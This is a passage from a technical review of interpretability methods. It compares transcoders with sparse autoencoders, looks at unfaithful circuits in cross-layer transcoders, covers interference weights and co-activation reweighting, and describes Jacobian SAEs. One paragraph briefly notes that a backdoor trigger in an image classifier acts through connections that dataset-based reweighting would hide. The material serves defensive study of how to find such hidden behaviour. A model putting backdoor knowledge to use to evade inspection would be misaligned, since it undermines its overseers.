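Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders did as well as MLP-output SAEs or better, even though an SAE receives the vector it has to reproduce. They tested both on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, which have about 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In each model, they replaced an MLP's output with each reconstruction and measured the rise in the model's loss at different levels of sparsity. The transcoders' advantage seemed to grow with model size. But the researchers had tuned the learning rate on transcoders and then used it for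 both, and they acknowledge that SAEs might have outperformed transcoders with other settings.

They also compared interpretability. One rater judged 50 transcoder features and 50 SAE features from layer 15 of Pythia-410M, shuffled together, by the passages that activated them most. The rater found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features, a difference that could easily be chance. The result is also weak evidence about MLP-output SAEs, because this SAE was trained on the MLP's input so that its encoder vectors would be in the same space as the transcoder's.

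Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, made the comparison with MLP-output SAEs directly. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature and then used it to judge whether the feature would be active on new passages (chance is 50%). They also tested skip transcoders, which add a matrix that maps the input straight to the output:

TC(x) = b_dec + f_1·d_1 + f_2·d_2 + … + W_skip·x

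| Model | Active features | Accuracy: SAE | Transcoder | Skip | Loss increase: SAE | Transcoder | Skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.9% | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 67.2% | 77.5% | 81.1% | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 72.7% | – | 83.8% | 0.49% | – | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 71.7% | – | 79.4% | 1.50% | – | 1.00% |
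| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 75.8% | – | 79.6% | 1.60% | – | 0.53% |

Transcoder features were easier to explain in every comparison. The plain transcoder did worse than the SAE on loss, which contradicts the earlier result. But its loss also got worse when it was allowed more active features, which suggests a problem with training.

Paulo and colleagues argue that the skip connection helps because it acts on directions that the transcoder's active features miss. Wherever the same set of neurons is on, a ReLU MLP is a linear map that can act on many directions at once, but a transcoder with 32 active features can act on at most 32.

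The skip connection complicates weight-based analysis because it adds a second path from feature j to feature i, with strength e_i·W_skip·d_j. This strength is also input-invariant, but there are no sparse features along the path to interpret. Paulo and colleagues left the analysis of W_skip for future work and did not trace any circuits.

Mazur and colleagues ran a closely matched test on FLUX.1[schnell], an image generator with separate MLPs for text and image tokens. For each token type at each of three depths, they trained three SAEs and three transcoders to reproduce the same MLP outputs. The SAEs and transcoders had the same architecture and training setup and differed only in their input. At equal sparsity, the transcoders' error was comparable or modestly lower in all six cases.

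Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a small language model that, unlike these models, comes with a list of true features. They trained it on children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP be active at a time. In automated tests, its neurons were much more interpretable than those of an ordinary model with the same loss. The researchers then trained an SAE and a transcoder on the third MLP, each with the correct number of features and the correct sparsity.

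The transcoder's normalized error was 0.010, against 0.038 for the SAE. To see whether each had found the real units, the researchers matched every neuron's output vector to the closest decoder vector. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The transcoder also scored higher at other sparsity levels and against other SAE designs.

The test favors transcoders because this MLP has the same form as one, so a transcoder could have copied it exactly. Even so, the trained transcoder scored only 0.709, which corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. It reproduced the MLP's output with 1% error but did not recover the units that produced it.

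### Matching outputs with a different mechanism

The fixed number d_j·e_i describes the transcoders, and it describes the model only if the transcoders compute their outputs the same way the model does. The training loss does not require this. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, regards this as the main risk of moving from SAEs to transcoders. A transcoder models a computation, and many different computations can give the same outputs on the training data. Because an SAE models what an activation contains, features that are interpretable and reconstruct the activation may be awkward for studying computation, but they aren't misleading.

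He demonstrates the problem with a layer that takes the absolute value of each input:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs finds these two features for each entry. Olah then made one input, with 1 in its first three entries and 0 elsewhere, appear in 5% of the data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that detects this input and produces the whole output, though the original layer has no such unit. The extra feature lowers the sparsity penalty because it replaces three active features with one. Such features became more common with more repetition and with a stronger penalty.

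Someone who read the transcoder's weights would conclude that the layer had memorized an example. Real training text contains many repeated passages, and language models memorize some of them, so it can be hard to tell whether the layer or the transcoder memorized a given passage.

Olah proposes training the transcoder to match the MLP's Jacobian as well as its output. The Jacobian is the matrix of slopes of every output with respect to every input. In the toy problem, this removed the memorizing feature but left some other features slightly distorted. He doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, because superposition adds small slopes that don't correspond to any feature. He presents all of this as preliminary.

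*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that in real language models, transcoder features that do not closely resemble a single neuron fail to match the MLP's Jacobian and vary more between training runs.

Errors also accumulate when transcoders replace many MLPs at once. Mazur and colleagues replaced 32 MLPs of FLUX.1[schnell] at every step of image generation, and the internal representation of the finished image had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 with the original. When they explained image features on particular prompts, transcoder features accounted for 46% of the total and error terms for 30%.

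### Cross-layer transcoders

Similar features often appear in several consecutive layers, which makes circuits long and repetitive. Researchers at Anthropic therefore introduced the cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the stream at one layer but has a separate decoder vector for that layer and for every later one. The prediction for the MLP at layer m is

ŷ_m = sum over all layers l ≤ m of W_dec(l→m)·f_l

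where f_l holds the activations of the features that read at layer l. All layers train together.

Feature j can now affect a later feature i through several MLP outputs. If j reads at layer l and i at layer m, their virtual weight is still a fixed number, the sum of the dot products of e_i with j's decoder vectors for layers l to m − 1.

According to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), cross-layer transcoders are generally sparser than per-layer transcoders at a given error, but take more computation to train and more memory to run. That study used per-layer transcoders, one for each MLP, on the Qwen-3 models. Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research, lists open tools that support both kinds and notes that the company Goodfire has used cross-layer transcoders to study the greater-than circuits in GPT-2.

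The reconstruction is still far from complete. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B with an average of 10 active features per layer across its 36 layers. When every layer had exactly 10, the transcoder left 28% of the variance unexplained on average, and over 40% in the middle layers. When the layers shared one budget of active features, the average fell only to 27%. Weight-based connections between such features therefore leave out more than a quarter of the variance in the MLPs' outputs.

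### Do cross-layer transcoders skip steps?

Olah notes that an ordinary transcoder is limited in how far it can diverge from the model, because it has to match the true state after every MLP using a single nonlinear step. A cross-layer transcoder is less constrained, since an early feature can directly produce output for a much later layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) shows that the resulting explanation can omit steps the model actually performs.

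They built a two-layer network by hand that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is +1 or −1 and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

ReLU(a − b − 1), ReLU(b − a − 1), ReLU(c − d − 1), ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a is +1 and b is −1, the first neuron outputs 1. The second layer adds the four outputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so its result is positive only if both XORs are true.

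With enough pressure for sparsity, a cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs without using any second-layer features. It used eight first-layer features as a lookup table. Four of them recognized the four input combinations that make the whole expression true and wrote the final answer directly. A per-layer transcoder was equally accurate, and its second-layer features read only the four intermediate values, as the real second layer does.

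Here the cross-layer transcoder has input-invariant weights and predicts every output correctly, but its weights show the wrong circuit. They connect the inputs directly to the answer, bypassing the intermediate values. In the real network, cutting the link between the two layers removes the answer.

Lange and colleagues trace this to the sparsity penalty, which rises little when an already active feature also writes to further layers. If the penalty depends only on the number of active features, the extra decoder vectors don't increase it. If it depends on the length of the decoder vectors, the usual method joins all of a feature's vectors into one long vector, so four of equal length incur twice the penalty of one, rather than four times.

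The evidence from language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while jointly trained per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers. Zhuo and colleagues also found an uneven distribution in Qwen3-8B. When the layers could share a budget of active features, the third layer received 13.8 per token and the last layer received 0.9.

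When Lange and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder in Gemma-2-2B, nearly all contributions to the top prediction came from the first two layers. With per-layer transcoders, the contributions were spread evenly across the layers. Different groups trained the two sets of transcoders, so some of the difference could be due to training.

The choice of substitute can change the explanation of a behavior. Gemma-2-2B has memorized the MIT software license and predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer transcoders had a general feature for lists of present-tense verbs that worked together with features that promote forms of "sell". The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to the general feature, which suggested that the prediction was pure memorization.

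The researchers checked that the general feature was not an artifact of this one text. It was active in the expected place on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of verbs and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing it changed the prediction to "selling" and had a similar effect on a made-up license. The model therefore probably uses the general feature, but these tests don't show how much the prediction depends on it. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the cross-layer transcoder could be right in this case, and they still describe the evidence from real models as preliminary in the abstract of the ICML 2026 version.

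One reader of the original post argued that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it makes wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy network on values other than +1 and −1. The authors thought this was worth trying but replied that two different mechanisms can agree on every input, so faithfulness requires more than correct predictions. Their stricter definition is the relevant one for finding out whether a model reasons through intermediate steps, but the reader's test would be more informative for predicting the model's behavior.

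The fix that the paper presents as most promising, but does not test, is to penalize the length of each decoder vector separately, so that writing to more layers would increase the penalty. Another reader tried this on Qwen 3 and saw little change in how active features were distributed over the layers. If that result holds up, the way the lengths are combined is not the main cause. The paper also suggests limiting each feature to the next few layers, which would reduce the compute needed for training but would still allow the feature to skip steps within that range.

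To check a particular case, they recommend cutting the connection between two layers in the original model. The behavior should survive if the layers only reinforce the same feature, but fail if the later layer depends on an intermediate result from the earlier one. This is easy in the toy network because every value has its own dimension. In a language model, one first has to find the direction that carries the intermediate result and then run the model on text.

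## Which strong weights between features have no effect?

A large virtual weight means that one feature would strongly affect another if it were active at the right time. Many of these weights have no effect because the first feature is never active at such a time, or because other contributions always outweigh its effect. Researchers call them interference weights. They arise because the model has far more features than its residual stream has dimensions, so they would remain even if a transcoder copied the model's mechanism perfectly.

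### How many large weights arise by chance?

The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so in a dictionary of 16,384 features some decoder vectors must overlap. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on this overlap. For d unit vectors in m dimensions, the squared dot products between different vectors add up to at least d(d − m)/m, counting each pair twice. Here the bound is about 100,000, which corresponds to a typical dot product of at least 0.019.

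Random directions come close to that minimum. The dot product of two random vectors of length one has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√2,304, or about 0.021. Suppose a later feature's encoder vector has length one and is unrelated to all 16,384 decoder vectors in an earlier layer. By chance, about 0.135% of those decoder vectors, or 22 features, will have a weight more than three standard deviations above zero (above 0.0625), and the largest weight will be about 0.08. A feature in the model's last layer has 25 such dictionaries upstream, which raises the number to about 550. A rule that selects connections because they are outliers, like the one in *Circuit Insights*, has to allow for these chance outliers.

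The calculation is only a baseline, because trained vectors are not random and encoder vectors vary in length. It still shows why small chance weights can have little effect. If 60 unrelated features are active, each with an activation of 1, their combined contribution has a standard deviation of about 0.16. A relevant feature with the same activation and a weight of 1 contributes 1, so a threshold of 0.5 blocks nearly all of the noise but not the relevant feature.

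### Why large weights can survive training

Some interference weights are much larger than chance would produce. Shi and colleagues give an example with three features in two dimensions, at angles of 120 degrees to each other. Each feature reads along its own direction, so its weight to itself is 1 and its weight to each of the others is −½. When one feature is active, the other two receive a negative input, which a ReLU sets to zero. The weights of −½ therefore have no effect as long as only one feature is active at a time. If all three are equally active, they cancel exactly, and no decoder could distinguish the result from an empty input.

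Positive weights can be harmless for a similar reason. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) uses the example of features for marine biology and abstract algebra, which almost never occur in the same text. Suppose the weight from the marine biology feature to the algebra feature is 0.3. In a text on algebra, the marine biology feature is inactive and contributes nothing. In a text on marine biology, it might have an activation of 3 and contribute 0.9, but the algebra feature stays off if its threshold is 2 and little else contributes to it. The model's output is the same as it would be with a weight of zero, so training doesn't push the weight down. Training may even favor overlap between the directions of these two features, because it leaves more room for features that do occur together.

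A weight that comes from overlap between features may still be useful if the features often occur together. According to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), a model can arrange such features so that their interference reinforces the signal.

### Interference in a toy model

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied networks small enough to test every weight. Their simplest network computes

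y = ReLU(WᵀW·x + b)

The network learns to reproduce 100 input features, each active 2% of the time. The matrix W compresses them into 20 dimensions, and its transpose Wᵀ maps them back to 100. The entries of WᵀW correspond to virtual weights. Without the compression, each feature would need a connection only to itself, so any connection between two different features is a side effect of the compression.

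Interference can be defined in two ways. One is the difference between a weight and its ideal value, the value it would have without the compression. The other counts a weight as interference if removing it doesn't raise the loss. These definitions can disagree. If a weight should be 1 but is 0.8, it has interference of −0.2 under the first definition, but counts as real under the second because removing it would raise the loss.

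When the researchers trained the network twice from different random starting points, the real weights were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. "Towards Monosemanticity" had shown a similar pattern in scatter plots of logit weights from two language models. In another toy model, the features came in two sets of 100 that were never active together. The weights between the sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative.

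In the simplest network, ignoring small weights would remove most of the interference. This doesn't work for the base64 feature in "Towards Monosemanticity", whose real and interfering weights overlap in size. To reproduce the overlap, the researchers compressed 128 features into 16 dimensions and trained the network to compute connections between different features. Real and interfering weights then covered much of the same range, so no cutoff on size could separate them. The researchers had to choose the connections carefully to get this result, and the overlap did not last when they trained the network to convergence. They describe the whole note as very preliminary.

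Testing each weight by its effect on the loss is impractical in a large model, because ten million features form 100 trillion pairs. Olah and colleagues therefore compared scores that take less compute, based on a weight's size, its average contribution and how often it is used. They judged each score by how well it identified weights whose removal raised the loss by more than 0.0001. The scores looked much more promising when judged by the total benefit of the weights they found than by how many they found, since the weights they miss tend to matter less.

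### Global weights in cross-layer transcoders

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) encountered the problem in real language models. They trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku and up to 10 million on an 18-layer research model. The virtual weights between these features again cover only the direct path through the residual stream.

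One feature in the 18-layer model promotes the names of games. Many of its strongest virtual weights connected it to features that were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games. Others connected it to features that made sense, including one for ultimate frisbee and another that promotes game names.

The researchers then checked how often strongly connected features are active together. They sampled 1,000 features used in addition problems and examined all of their connections on about 150 million tokens. Most of the smallest weights joined features that were never active together. Even among the largest one in a million weights, a significant share of the positive ones were unused. Some of these may be used on rare text that the sample missed. Large negative weights are harder to judge, because if an earlier feature reliably turns off a later one, the two will never be active together.

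### Weighting by co-activation

One way to reduce interference is to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how active the two features are together. Let V be the virtual weight from feature j to a later feature i. The expected residual attribution (ERA), which Dunefsky and colleagues had also computed, is

ERA = E[f_j · 1(f_i > 0)] · V

E is the average over all tokens in a dataset, and 1(f_i > 0) equals 1 when feature i is active and 0 otherwise. ERA is therefore the average contribution of feature j, counting only the tokens where feature i is active. Ameisen and colleagues also introduced a target-weighted version, TWERA:

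TWERA = (E[f_i·f_j] / E[f_i]) · V

This gives more weight to tokens where feature i is strongly active, because weak activations are often polysemantic. Dividing by E[f_i] stops a later feature from scoring high merely because it is often active.

In the following made-up example, the later feature is active on 1% of tokens, always with an activation of 2:

| Earlier feature | V | Activation when the later feature is active | ERA | TWERA |
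|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | always 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 4 on half of the tokens, otherwise 0 | 0.006 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.02 | always 40 | 0.008 | 0.8 |

Both measures remove A, which has the largest weight but never contributes. They also rank C above B, although C's virtual weight is only a fifteenth of B's.

When the researchers ranked the game feature's connections by TWERA, many more of the top ones were interpretable. The frisbee feature and the other game-name feature stayed near the top, while many unrelated features dropped out. But many connections with extremely small virtual weights, like C in the example, had high TWERA values. The researchers conclude that TWERA removes interference and also changes which of the remaining connections look important. It also handles inhibition poorly, since the TWERA value is at or near zero when one feature turns another off.

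They had more success without reweighting on a narrow task. They gave the models all 10,000 addition problems with two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features active on at least ten problems. In the 18-layer model, 2,931 features were prominent on these problems. Most of the virtual weights between the selected features made sense. Features for the numbers being added connect to features for combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9, and these connect to features for the sum. The data determine which features to include, but the strength of each connection comes only from the weights.

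### Is a reweighted connection still weight-based?

Strengths measured by ERA and TWERA depend on the dataset. If feature B in the table is active on web text but never on computer code, its TWERA is 0.6 on the web text and 0 on the code, even though the model is the same. ERA averages the contributions that an input-dependent method would measure on each prompt. *Circuit Insights* argues that TWERA can differ greatly from the underlying weights and is therefore of limited use as a purely weight-based method.

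The case for accepting this is that reweighting finds connections that matter. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, trained cross-layer transcoders on three image models and multiplied each virtual weight by how often the two features are active together. For each of 50 kinds of object, they took the ten earlier features with the strongest connections and fixed them at their average activation. They then measured how accurately the model still classified the images:

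| Model | Unchanged | Random features | Top by virtual weight | Top by co-activation | Top by product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| DINO | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Supervised model | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

Using the product of weights and co-activation identified more important features than using either alone in all three models, so the weights add information that co-activation lacks. The advantage is large for CLIP and the supervised model. For DINO it is only 0.05 over the raw weights, less than the 0.06 change in CLIP's accuracy from removing random features.

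Reweighted connections also help predict what a feature does. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that are active on the word "green" and promote similar tokens. By TWERA weight, one connects mainly to features for hexadecimal color codes, and the other to features for naming colors. When a prompt asked for the color of grass, suppressing the color-naming feature changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the color-code feature had no effect. Suppressing the color-code feature did change the answer to a question about the hexadecimal value of green.

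The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, in which only one feature per group affected the model's answer. A language model ranked the features in each group, and the score was the position of the feature that affected the answer, where 0 is first place and random guessing averages 0.5. The score was 0.457 when the language model saw only the text that activates each feature most. Adding the tokens that the feature promotes improved the score to 0.446, while adding its strongest later connections, as measured by TWERA, improved it to 0.381. The improvement is modest and the sample is small. The researchers also did not compare TWERA with raw virtual weights, so the test supports looking at later connections but does not show that reweighting is necessary.

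Reweighting hides behavior that the dataset doesn't trigger. A backdoor, such as the black diamond in the image classifier described earlier, acts through connections that are inactive on ordinary data. ERA and TWERA computed on ordinary images would set those connections to zero, even though finding such behavior is one of the main reasons to read the weights.

Another experiment by Chen and colleagues supports this objection. They searched for features with a strong weight to a class but little co-activation on images of that class, and treated them as misleading cues that the model relies on. In the supervised model, they found a graffiti feature for freight cars and a bird-feeder feature for hummingbirds, both of which earlier work had identified as shortcuts. But in their main method, the same combination of a high weight and low co-activation counts as interference and lowers a connection's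 score.

Interference may also affect behavior on unusual inputs. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that it helps cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. They think alignment research can probably ignore interference weights, but are not fully convinced. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong et al. (2026) found that two small models shared some counterintuitive interference patterns. Interventions based on these patterns changed the behavior of larger models in predictable ways, which would be surprising if interference were purely random.

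Both sides are reasonable, because they want to know different things. Discounting connections that ordinary text never uses makes sense for explaining what a model does on such text, but finding out what it might do on other text requires the raw weights, including many that will turn out to be irrelevant.

### Finding harmful weights in a trained transformer

The game-name example suggests interference but doesn't prove it, because a connection that looks strange to a person might still be useful to the model. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* settles this for individual weights by measuring their effect on the loss. It replaces the MLP of a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters with a transcoder of 4,096 features. All the connections between tokens, positions, features and logits add up to about 331 million virtual weights.

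They scored each weight in two ways. Its helpfulness is the average increase in the loss when one removes it, so a harmful weight has a negative score. Its effectiveness measures how much it changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. For a weight w from a source with activation s to a token that the model gives probability p, the effectiveness is

½ · w² · E[s²·p·(1 − p)]

This is close to zero if the token is always very unlikely when the source is active, no matter how large w is. The scores are quite similar to those from expected attribution and also depend on the dataset.

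The clearest example is the largest direct weight from the token "IN", as in "ACETYLCHOLINE". It promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so it can only make predictions worse. The weight persists because other parts of the model reliably outweigh it, and it is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When the weights are ranked by effectiveness, "E", the correct next token in "ACETYLCHOLINE", comes second.

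Raw weights are sometimes informative. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights promote parts of Chinese characters and are very helpful. But for a feature that responds to word endings in French and other European languages, the largest weights promote Arabic script. Ranking the weights by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down but leaves some harmful weights mixed in with the helpful ones.

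A large weight can also have little net effect because another path cancels it. One feature is active on line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive weights come from positions in the text. The same positions affect the feature through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel, leaving a roughly constant value. Someone who read only the direct weights would wrongly conclude that the feature tracks position.

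Many virtual weights were unnecessary. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01, from 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The remaining 15% still amount to about 50 million weights. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, though most of the benefit came from a few. Keeping about 2.4% of all weights would preserve 90% of the total benefit, and keeping 13.6% would preserve 99%. The 2.4% alone is about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. These estimates add up the effects of individual weights, so removing many at once could have a different effect.

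The researchers doubt that a better way to score individual weights would make the model much sparser, because so many of the weights are helpful. They think a different set of units might make it sparser. For example, units that group tokens by language or part of speech could let a single connection replace many separate ones.

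## Can features be trained to have few connections?

The number of connections depends on the choice of features, even when the model's weights are fixed. Suppose two input features have activations x₁ and x₂, and an MLP writes x₁ + x₂ along one output direction and x₁ − x₂ along a perpendicular one. If the output features lie along these two directions, each depends on both inputs, which makes four connections. If they lie along the diagonals instead, one receives √2·x₁ and the other √2·x₂, so there are only two connections.

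Ordinary SAE training does nothing to favor the second choice. The loss depends only on how well the SAE reconstructs one vector and how many features are active, not on any other SAE. This may partly explain why 512 first-layer features had unusually strong connections to the Python feature described earlier. Several researchers have therefore tried training features explicitly to have few connections.

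### Fitting a sparse linear map

The simplest approach ignores the MLP's weights altogether. In December 2023, researchers trained SAEs on the residual stream before each MLP of Pythia-70M and on the MLP's output. They then fitted a matrix W that predicts the output features from the input features:

f_out ≈ W·f_in

To see how much a linear map would miss, they also fitted a small MLP to the same task and compared the two errors for each output feature. They counted a feature as linear if the linear map's error was less than 0.001 above the MLP's. By this standard 78% of the features in layer 1 were linear, 96–98% in layers 2 to 4, and 99.1% in layer 5.

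The researchers acknowledged that the threshold was somewhat arbitrary. Rare features can also pass it almost automatically. For example, if a feature has an activation of 2 on one token in 10,000 and 0 on the rest, a map that always predicts zero has a mean squared error of only 0.0004.

With a penalty on the size of the weights in W, some features had short and readable formulas. One output feature in layer 1 was approximately

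0.26·(former) + 0.23·(old) + 0.10·(young)

where each word stands for an input feature that is active on it. The output feature is active on all three words, about half as strongly on "young" as on the others, so it works like a weighted OR. Another was approximately

0.68·("said" in many contexts) − 0.21·("said" after a quotation)

The researchers read this as "said" AND NOT "after a quotation", because the output feature is active on words like "said" when no quotation precedes them. The weights alone don't show that the cancellation is complete. If both input features had an activation of 1, the result would still be 0.47, and the second feature would have to be more than three times as active as the first to bring it to zero.

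W is the same for every input, but it is fitted to data, not taken from the model. If two input features usually occur together, the fit may give weight to one that the MLP ignores. The researchers call their results correlational, and a reader asked for metrics that they hadn't reported. In their own test on attention, many features in the attention layers' outputs also seemed to be linear functions of the features at the same token, even though attention mainly brings in information from other tokens. A good linear fit is therefore weak evidence about how the model computes a feature.

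### Jacobian sparse autoencoders

Farnik and colleagues keep the real MLP between the two sets of features. They train one TopK SAE on the MLP's input x and another on its output y, and add a penalty on the slopes that connect them:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + (λ/k²)·(sum of |J_ij|)

J_ij is the slope of output feature i with respect to input feature j. These slopes form the Jacobian of the function that decodes the input features, applies the MLP and encodes the result. Each SAE keeps k features active, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

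The diagonal example shows why such a penalty favors fewer connections. The four slopes of size 1 add up to 4, while the two slopes of size √2 add up to about 2.8, so the penalty is lower with two connections. The total strength is the same, since the sum of squares is 4 in both cases.

Computing every slope would be impractical, because a pair of SAEs with 32,000 features each has about a billion slopes per token. But a TopK SAE sets all but k features to zero, and Farnik and colleagues define the function so that slopes involving an inactive feature are also zero. With k = 32, only 1,024 slopes per token remain. Each is the gradient of one feature with respect to another, as in linearization, and three matrix multiplications compute them all at once. Training a pair on Pythia-70M took 72 minutes, compared with 33 for a single ordinary SAE, so the penalty added little to the time needed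 to train two SAEs.

The MLP's weights stay fixed. Training changes only the encoder and decoder vectors, to find features with few strong slopes between them in the existing MLP.

In Pythia-410M, setting λ = 0.5 greatly reduced the number of slopes above 0.01, and the SAEs preserved the model's predictions only slightly less well than ordinary SAEs. Automated interpretability scores were about the same. In the smaller models, raising λ above 1 reduced quality, almost entirely in the output SAE.

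Farnik and colleagues found that the penalty mostly made the slopes sparser, rather than just shrinking them all. Measures that depend on all the slopes fell, while measures that depend mostly on the largest slopes stayed roughly the same.

The strongest connections they inspected were generally interpretable. In one pair from Pythia-410M, both features activate on tokens such as "didn" and "couldn", just before the "'t". But a connection between two features with nearly the same meaning explains little about what the MLP computes. The researchers left a fuller study of such pairs for later, tested only Pythia models, whose MLPs are not gated, and studied one MLP at a time.

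### The cost in reconstruction

In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparser slopes make it possible to remove more connections. They used a four-layer model with 216,000 parameters, trained on Shakespeare. For each MLP, they ranked the connections between input and output features by importance, kept only the top n, and measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original. Their score is the area under the curve of this change as n varies, so lower is better.

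Jacobian SAEs improved the total score by 8.5% over ordinary TopK SAEs, but they were better in only two of the four layers, by 25% and 10%. They were 14% worse in the last layer and about seven times worse in the first, although the first layer's scores were too small to affect the total much. The comparison also favored Jacobian SAEs, because the researchers used the same score to choose the best λ for each layer.

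A second version of the score helps to explain the small gain. It measures the change from the model with both SAEs inserted, which largely removes the effect of poor reconstruction. In the third layer, the two versions moved in opposite directions as the penalty grew:

| λ | Score against the original model | Score against the model with SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary SAEs) | 1.57 | 1.03 |
| 0.0033 | 1.42 | 0.71 |
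| 0.0047 | 2.49 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 4.03 | 0.10 |

(All scores are in units of 100,000.)

At the strongest penalty, the score for the connections falls by about 90%, but the SAEs describe the original model much less well. Only moderate penalties improve both scores. In the last layer, no penalty improved either score. Fillingham and colleagues suggest that they may not have tried the right values of λ, or that some MLPs may not have sparse connections for this method to find.

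The same study proposes sharing features between layers, so that a feature passing unchanged through the residual stream doesn't need new connections at every step. These "staircase" SAEs scored 63% better across whole transformer blocks when the researchers divided the score by the number of possible connections. Without that division they scored 29% worse, because sharing features creates many more possible connections.

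### From one input to every input

A Jacobian describes the MLP at one input. Three further things would have to be true for it to describe a connection in general.

The slope would have to stay the same as the input feature's activation changes. Farnik and colleagues found that this is mostly true. In a sample of 10,000 pairs, the output feature responded linearly in 88% of cases. In another 10%, it stayed at zero up to some point, then jumped and rose linearly. The other 2% fitted neither description. The slope can still miss a connection when there is a jump. In Pythia-70M, about 2% of pairs had a slope near zero, but lowering the input feature by 1 caused a large change by pushing the output feature out of the top k.

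The slope would also have to stay the same when other features change. Linearity in one feature doesn't guarantee this, as the two-neuron example showed. Farnik and colleagues provide some evidence by reporting how the slope between individual pairs of features varies across tokens. In one layer of Pythia-70M, the slope had an average size of 0.013 and an average standard deviation of 0.004. In Pythia-410M, the figures were 0.0019 and 0.0009. A connection typically varied by about 30% of its size in the first model and 46% in the second, so an average slope is informative but not exact. Many of these estimates rest on very few tokens, because half of the pairs were active together no more than three times in the first model's sample and six in the second's.

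Finally, the list of strong connections would have to stay short across all inputs combined. The penalty applies to each token separately, so an output feature could have only three strong connections on each token but hundreds in total if the three differ from token to token.

Restricting the Jacobian to active features also leaves out any feature that an intervention would turn on. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how often this happens between TopK SAEs one layer apart on the residual stream. In 74–89% of cases, setting one feature to zero changed which features the next SAE selected. When it did, the features that entered or left the selection accounted for at least about three-quarters of the total squared change. Most of this came from the TopK rule, since the share was only 5% for a pair of ReLU SAEs.

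These SAEs span a whole block, including attention, so the percentages may not apply to an MLP alone. They still show how a gradient can be accurate for pairs of active features, as Farnik and colleagues found, yet miss much of an intervention's effect. On one pair of SAEs, Li reduced the median error from 0.74 to 0.12 by predicting the change in every feature's pre-activation and reapplying the TopK rule. But the corrected features predicted the model's choice of verb form less accurately. The features that entered or left the TopK set added up to a larger change than the model made, so some of the apparent effect came from the SAE.

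Much like linearization with an averaged gradient, Jacobian SAEs therefore derive connection strengths from both the model's weights and slopes measured on text. The features are also trained to keep those slopes sparse. The method does not guarantee that connections stay fixed for inputs unlike those in the training data.

### Sparse links from a transcoder to an SAE

If a transcoder replaces the MLP, the connections to an MLP-output SAE are also fixed. The SAE's encoder takes the transcoder's output as input, so each connection is the dot product of a transcoder decoder vector and an SAE encoder vector. If only a few of these dot products were large, one could tell from the weights which transcoder features drive an MLP-output feature, and then which earlier features drive those.

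In a forum comment, Dunefsky describes an attempt to do this by penalizing the absolute values of these dot products while training the transcoder. The transcoder features were often polysemantic, and their connections to the SAE features looked "somewhat bizarre". Dunefsky paused the project but thought the idea might work with further changes.

The comment includes a graph of the connection strengths to one SAE feature, but doesn't explain the result. One possible cause is that the penalty favors merging unrelated patterns into one transcoder feature. If two such patterns both drive the same SAE feature, detecting them with separate transcoder features takes two connections, while a single feature that detects both needs only one. As long as the patterns rarely occur together, merging them doesn't make it harder to keep few features active. Merging therefore reduces the number of connections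 but makes the connected transcoder features harder to understand.

### Masking the virtual weights

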